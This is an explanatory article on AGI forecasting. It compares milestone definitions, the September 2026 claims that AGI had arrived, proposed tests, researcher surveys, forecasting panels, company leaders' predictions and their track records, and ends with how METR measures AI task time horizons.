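# How Far Away Is AGI? Timelines, Consistency Across Tasks, and the Balance Between Scaling and Research

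## What a forecast of AGI predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across virtually all cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning, calculating and judging, as opposed to physical tasks like lifting or welding. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach AGI or another stated milestone.

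As of late 2026, published timelines for AGI range from "already" to the middle of the century and beyond. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said in September that AGI was here, as The Next Web reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that some leaders of the companies building the most capable models expected AGI within one to four years. It puts the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s and the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers at 2047. The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they are forecasting different things.

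A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings. Training automatically adjusts those settings until the program's output fits its data. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, usually a later stage, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, for instance by running programs or operating a web browser. Training and running models both require compute, which means processing power and the hardware that supplies it.

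### The milestones

Forecasts of AGI use different milestones, and whether AI must be able to do a building inspector's job depends on the milestone. The inspector reads the plans of a house, climbs into the roof, decides whether a crack matters and writes a report. Surveys of AI researchers use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the Automated Coder (AC), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

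| Milestone | Reached when | The inspector's job at that point |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI matches people across virtually all cognitive tasks | AI handles the plans, the judgement and the report; a person may still have to climb |
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Machines do every part of it, climbing included, for less money |
| FAOL | Machines could fully automate every occupation | An employer could run inspections with no inspectors |
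| AC | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Possibly unchanged |
| SAR | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Possibly unchanged |
| TED-AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI does the desk work as well as the best inspectors alive; the climbing remains open |

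AC and SAR describe events inside AI companies. Forecasters care about them because AI that speeds up AI research could make the other milestones arrive sooner. TED-AI is a stricter standard than AGI, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) label it "AGI" when they plot how their views have changed. Their plots therefore can't be compared directly with forecasts of AI with ordinary human ability, which is a different event.

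The choice of milestone can change the forecast date by decades. The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and others, which Sarma and colleagues cite, gave a median of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The 69-year gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, and if machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to name an occupation they could not take over. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some delay, but the milestone concerns what machines could take over, regardless of when employers adopt them. A good part of the gap probably comes from people reacting differently to the words "occupation" and "task". Even with the definition held fixed, framing can shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years.

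Companies have added their own definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because it says "most", a system could qualify while humans were still better at many jobs, such as building inspection. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to at least $100 billion in profits, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Profits depend on sales and pricing as well as ability, so a mediocre system with enough paying customers could pass that test, while a brilliant one sold at cost would fail. The two companies rewrote their deal in April 2026, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

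### Reading the numbers

A full forecast is a curve that gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each date. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave two points on such a curve, a 60% chance of AC by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These imply a 20% chance that AC arrives between those dates, or about four percentage points a year, and a 20% chance that it arrives later or never. The median date, when the probability reaches 50%, is before January 2030. Halstead's model had produced 70% and nearly 90% for the same two dates, which Halstead felt were too confident and lowered.

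The median differs from the most likely year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster in December 2026 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, and spreads the other 49% thinly over later decades and "never". The most likely year is 2028, though the forecaster is 85% sure that AGI will not arrive then. The median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%. "AGI is X years away" could therefore mean two years or five. The mean could be much larger, or undefined, since "never" has no date.

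Real forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape. One reason, given in an exchange on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that growth in compute and human research labour slows in later years, so progress that does not happen soon may take a long time. A forecaster whose expected date moves later may therefore also become less certain about it, because the probability is now spread over more years.

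*AI 2027* shows how easily readers mistake a date for a prediction. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes one path in detail and has a year in its title. In January 2026, after news reports misdescribed their later forecasts, its authors replied that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than AC, had been 2030. Medians also differ within the group. In the spring of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

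Some forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have given their dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Before that, their supplementary materials implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of them were assuming none. If *p* is the chance of AGI by some date without a slowdown, *q* the chance with one, and *s* the chance that a slowdown happens, the unconditional probability is (1 − *s*)*p* + *sq*. With made-up values of 60% for *p*, 30% for *q* and 40% for *s*, it is 48%, so the date is later than the median of the conditional forecast but earlier than the median of the unconditional one. Slowdowns are a practical possibility, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that he expected voluntary ones to become commonplace.

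Forecasts of what AI will be able to do also differ from forecasts of how widely it will be used. A forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027. A commenter offered a bet on whether employment in knowledge-based fields would fall 5% by the end of that year. The forecaster could lose that bet even if the forecast were right, because employers could take years to hand jobs over to AI that became able to do them in 2027.

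### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman told reporters "I think we're there" on AGI but left readers to decide for themselves, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In the spring he had put OpenAI at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. OpenAI's official account did not use the term AGI at the launch, and days earlier the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "a very poorly defined term".

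Huang hedged less, writing on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra and the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train it. He did not define AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts this as his third such declaration. In March he had accepted the podcaster Lex Fridman's definition, an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. In the same conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Nvidia sells the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, which is a reason to be suspicious of his claim but does not make it false.

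Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quotes that reply but agrees with Huang that AGI has arrived, though it uses its own definition. The first of Forrester's four stages of AGI requires a system to act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is far less than matching people at virtually everything they do with their minds.

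Others thought the announcement was years late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the first large language models, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, whereas an early language model was general, though barely articulate, because people could ask it anything. The argument is coherent, but under his definition the date of AGI has no bearing on when machines will match people. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term in the early 2000s, used Astra and concluded that it was not AGI. He found that it did nothing he could not do himself, only faster. That would hardly count against it, since a system that could do everything Goertzel does would easily qualify as AGI. His better objection is that Astra lacks a creative spark.

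The economist Basil Halperin, who uses a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI, said that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old playlists from one music service to another, and it succeeded only with three hours of his supervision. He also looks at real interest rates (rates after inflation) as a broader signal, since they should rise by roughly one percentage point for every point of extra growth that investors expect. They have risen three to four points since 2021, and he attributes part of that to spending on AI infrastructure, but Roytburg reports that Astra added little. Real rates are evidence about the growth that investors expect, which depends on adoption and profits as well as on what a model can do.

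### The proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and journal on the subject, responded to Huang and Brockman by comparing Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The oldest candidate is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Later ones include the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain, Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires a system to do jobs that people are paid for. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models,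 and nobody had evaluated Astra directly on several of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

The evidence for Astra was uneven. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It published no launch score on GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, as Tech Trenches pointed out in *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. GDPval is the closest OpenAI has to a measure of AGI as its charter defines it, but its tasks are single assignments, which fall well short of a job someone holds for months.

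It is not always clear which system to credit for a result. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an unreleased, more capable model generated the proposed proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society counts the result as evidence about what OpenAI can build, but not as something Astra did alone.

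Two recent frameworks try to measure breadth directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed ten cognitive faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and would require a system to score at least as well as the median adult in a representative sample on all ten. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also used ten domains, but took "a well-educated adult" as its standard. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57% on that team's measure. Kahn describes both frameworks as attempts to replace a vague idea with measurement. Because they compare AI with different groups of people, a system could pass the first and fail the second, and no experiment can show which group "human" should refer to.

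Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, took a more concrete route at the end of 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* they bet on ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI:

1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and explain the characters and the plot twist.
2. Do much the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies.
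3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably build bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description.
7. Write books of Pulitzer quality, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
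8. Write screenplays of Oscar quality on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel quality, again on the same terms.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

If AI manages eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; if not, Brundage gives $20,000. They left out physical tasks to keep robotics from deciding the outcome. The bet allows some tailoring of a system to each task, using around $1 million in compute and ten person-weeks of effort, but ten wholly separate systems would not count.

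Forrester complains that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence, and the arithmetic partly supports this. The bettors themselves describe the first four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, the next two as needing experts, and the last four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. An AI that did the first six perfectly would still lose unless it also did two of the last four, which puts the bar above AGI in the sense of matching people, though below TED-AI. The AI would not need a Pulitzer or an Oscar, because the ninth and tenth tasks would be enough.

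AI has recently progressed fastest on those two. At Astra's launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that by 6 September he thought Astra might manage one or two. The Navier–Stokes work is relevant to both the ninth and the tenth, although the amended terms of the tenth require 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A panel of judges with broad discretion decides the outcome. The judges may take months and may also rule on how general the winning systems are.

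## Surveys, forecasting panels and the predictions of AI leaders

The easiest way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to ask the people who work on it. The case for trusting their answers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who build or study AI understand it better than outsiders do, so their forecasts contain information about the date.
2. They all make errors, but different ones, and forecasts that are too early partly cancel forecasts that are too late.
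3. The median of many expert forecasts is therefore informative, and more accurate than most of the individual forecasts behind it.

Premise 1 is false if knowing how AI works today is little help in predicting when it will reach a distant milestone, and premise 2 is false if the experts are all biased in the same direction.

### What AI researchers expect

The medians of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL come from the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. For HLMI, respondents were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.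 They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in this one. The last shift, of thirteen years, took place over about fourteen months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The date for FAOL first moved later, from 2136 to 2164, and then fell to 2116.

These medians come from an average forecast, not from the middle researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that choices in both the fitting and the averaging can affect the date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 90%, 60%, 0% and 0%. The middle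 researcher thinks HLMI by 2040 is more likely than not, but the average is 49%, so the survey's median would fall after 2040.

The form of the question mattered even more. Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The time until HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving was 17 years (about 2040) for people who named years and 34 years (about 2057) for people who gave probabilities. That difference is bigger than the thirteen-year shift that made the survey famous. The shift still looks real, because even 34 years was shorter than the combined figure of 37 from 2022.

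Question order may explain part of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. Respondents did not answer these questions before the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

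*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out another inconsistency in the survey. The survey put the chance of HLMI at 25% by the early 2030s, yet the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Machines that do every task better than people can do AI research, so the chance of automating that job should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. Some of the discrepancy may come from comparing an averaged curve with a median answer. Still, people with a worked-out view of the date would not answer questions about their own profession this way, which counts against premise 1. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but may not be skilled at forecasting.

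AI Impacts, which runs the survey, released a newer wave in September 2026, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median is now 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%), of which 1,580 remained after they removed people invited by mistake. With a rate this low, the result depends on whether people who answer such surveys think like those who don't. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about seniority or location but less so about opinions. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, who see the strongest models first, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the organisers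 drew their names.

The bigger problem is that the survey is two years old, since researchers answered it in December 2024. A much smaller survey by the publication Cybernews, covering 103 researchers in early October 2026, gives some idea of what has changed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training, which is easier to satisfy than HLMI. More than half the respondents (52.4%) also thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, at least 18% must have held both views. That is possible if they expect the breakthrough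 soon, but some may not have compared their answers.

### Forecasting panels

If researchers lack skill at forecasting, surveys can also include people chosen for that skill. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, which were mostly about political events.

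The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in its eighth survey wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is harder than matching people and somewhat easier than TED-AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

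The 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it understates how far away the experts think AGI is. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does arrive this century gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers. The forecasts are also for the year when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, and given the arguments of September 2026, that agreement could easily come years after the system itself.

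The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. Both groups therefore expected AGI, as the panel defined it, about two decades after AI can usually do a programmer's day of work. Much of their disagreement with the heads of AI companies is about how long that gap will be.

The institute did not repeat an earlier AGI question in this wave, but it did repeat a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants gave a new answer within a point of their old one. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, dealt with risks,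 and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains no new date for AGI.

The LEAP survey asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose the "rapid" progress scenario in December 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert answered 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* reports as a 23% chance of that scenario. But a panellist's answer need not match the probability they give the scenario. Someone who was sure it would not happen, but expected 23% of colleagues to say it had, would answer 23%.

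Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute, gives an earlier date. In February 2026 its forecasters put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Nearly 2,000 people had contributed. Its question requires a single system to meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges may send text, images and audio.
- It assembles a complicated scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware.
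- It averages at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

80,000 Hours criticises this list as both too strict and too lenient. The model car condition makes the date depend on robotics, which lags behind. No condition requires AI to carry out a project lasting weeks or to have an original scientific idea, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus's forecasters have also changed their minds a great deal. In 2020 their median date was about 50 years away, and over the year to February 2026 it moved later by two years. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s, but this was before ChatGPT's release.

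### What the heads of AI companies say

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, moved the far end of his AGI forecast six years closer in ten months. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away, which means 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it was two to three years away, so 2028 or 2029, adding "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

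At a summit in India in February 2026, Hassabis put AGI "maybe in the next five to eight years", a slightly different range from December's. Hindustan Times' *Artificial general intelligence may be just 5 to 7 years away* changes the range in its headline and also reports him saying that systems with the autonomy of a PhD student are probably more than a decade away. He can hardly have meant both, since he defines AGI as having all human cognitive abilities, including long-term planning. The PhD remark is a paraphrase, so the reporter may have garbled it. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said on the podcast 20VC, also in 2026, that there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years, and that this matched his co-founder Shane Legg's 2010 forecast of AGI in 20 years. That comparison was fair until the summer, since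 2030 was inside or next to most of his ranges, but his October dates are earlier than Legg's.

None of these statements gives a full probability curve, and they may have purposes besides forecasting. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to get governments, economists and the public to take AGI seriously. He also still lists missing abilities, including continual learning, better memory and consistency across tasks.

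Other leaders have named earlier dates. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AGI was likely within a few years and possible by 2027, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in February that AI would reach human level on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026, and at Davos narrowed the second prediction to the end of that year.

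Leaders of AI companies profit from short timelines, which is a reason to expect their forecasts to be biased towards early dates. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that chief executives in any industry are usually far too optimistic about their own products, and that intelligence cannot outweigh "the sheer weight of incentives". People who thought AGI was 50 years off would also be less likely to found a company to build it. 80,000 Hours accepts all of this but still gives company leaders some weight, because it thinks they have the best view of the next generation of models and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Their record gives some idea of how large the bias is.

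### Whether the errors cancel

The value of asking many people depends on how much their errors have in common. Suppose that *n* forecasters each have a typical error of *σ* years, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The typical error of their average is then

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

A large survey can give a precise date that is badly wrong when the forecasters' errors are correlated. If 1,600 forecasters, about as many as in the latest AI Impacts survey, were each typically wrong by ten years and their errors were independent, their average would typically be off by three months. With a correlation of 0.1 it would be off by about three years, and with a correlation of 0.5 by about seven. Adding more forecasters would hardly change the last two figures. The ten-year error and the correlations are made up for illustration.

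Forecasters tend to revise their timelines in the same direction at the same time. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks prominent forecasters who had published at least two dates for roughly the same milestone, the point at which most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than people offer. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved later, including Amodei and the Metaculus community, and only one moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

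Some of this may be copying, since forecasters read each other's work and the groups overlap. Eli Lifland, for example, was a leader of the forecasting team Samotsvety and a co-author of *AI 2027*, so the two are not fully independent sources. But forecasters also see the same model releases, and if a release is real evidence, their forecasts should move together. Sarma and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates. This would be more convincing if the methods were as independent as they suggest, but a survey respondent, a Metaculus user and someone choosing the inputs to a model may all have been impressed by the same chatbot.

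FutureSearch's author points out that a rational forecaster should not be able to predict which way their own forecast will move next, but admits to having a feeling about it. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and expects to say 60% next year should already say something close to 60%. Hassabis's "nearer and nearer" may show the same problem, although a few moves in one direction can easily happen by chance, and the group as a whole has moved earlier, later and then earlier again.

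### The track record

Forecasters share errors, and the early ones were optimistic. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 believed they could solve machine intelligence in a single summer, as ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) recounts, and the field later had a running joke that AGI was always twenty years away. In the AI Impacts surveys, however, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by 27 years in eight, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024. Surveys don't show steady convergence on the truth either. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and found a median date for HLMI between 2040 and 2050, which is roughly the date researchers gave in 2024.

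Famous people's predictions have mostly failed when they named a near date. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026 and graded four as misses: Geoffrey Hinton on the end of radiologists, Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman on agents joining the workforce that year, and Amodei on AI writing 90% of code. The fifth, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was a hit. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably worse than average, and its verdicts don't show how large a miss was. Amodei's prediction was off by months, at least inside Anthropic, where the head of the company's coding product said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of its code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

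Less famous forecasters, by contrast, have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed about 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected too little. His own forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, the median LEAP expert predicted 14% in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd reports that AI was already at 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters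 expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

The worst forecast was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and Todd notes that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous one by the end of 2027.

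Company leaders' predictions were fairly accurate in Todd's comparison, though slightly too optimistic. Someone who took "within six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. If the same correction applied to Hassabis's two to three years, AGI would be two to nine years away. That would put it between 2028 and 2035, which includes the entire range he gave the previous December. But the correction is based on short-range predictions about products and benchmarks, so it may not hold for AGI.

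Skilled forecasters have not been clearly more accurate than subject experts so far. The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, including experts in particular risks and superforecasters. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, so the result is only loosely related to AI timelines.

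Recent forecasting errors suggest that the medians of 2042 and 2050 are also too late, but there are two reasons for caution. First, researchers have erred in the other direction before. AI Impacts asked about 18 individual tasks in 2016, and respondents in later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them. Second, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output, even though they were badly wrong about benchmarks. The LEAP experts had seen many of those benchmark results by May 2026, though not the September mathematics results, and their median was still 2050. An expert who holds that date after so many surprises has to believe that benchmark scores reveal little about how far away AGI is. That may be correct, but it needs an argument about what the benchmarks leave out, which a median doesn't include.

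## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Most benchmarks are poorly suited to forecasting AGI. Models go from scoring almost nothing to almost full marks within a few years, and researchers then write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, this leaves no long-term trend to extrapolate. In 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, avoided this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, on that scale, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Horizons have grown so regularly that many people extrapolate the trend to predict when AGI will arrive.

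### How METR measures it

For most of 2026 METR used 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take seconds and a few take more than a day. Each comes with written instructions, for example to write a function or train a small model, and a program that scores the result.

METR pays specialists, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task typically gets about four attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable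 times and relied on an expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts every task six times, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. The time the model takes doesn't affect its horizon, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

The next step is to fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

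The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right-hand side, *α* reflects how capable the model is, and *β* reflects how steeply its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). At 80% success, the odds are four to one and their logarithm is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((*α* − 1.39)/*β*).

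Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. METR does not use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the straight-line trend comes from the data.

### Why 50% and 80% are so far apart

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. By the formula, the two horizons differ by a factor of 2^(1.39/*β*), which for GPT-5 is about 5.5, so *β* is about 0.57. Doubling the length of a task therefore cut GPT-5's odds of success by only about 43%. Because the curve is so shallow, requiring slightly more reliability shortens the horizon a lot. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 30 seconds.

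The 30-second figure is only a rough estimate. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. But the calculation supports Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the famous chart is little evidence of reliable performance. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects a similar trend at higher success rates. If so, a stricter standard delays when AI reaches a given task length but doesn't change how fast that length grows.

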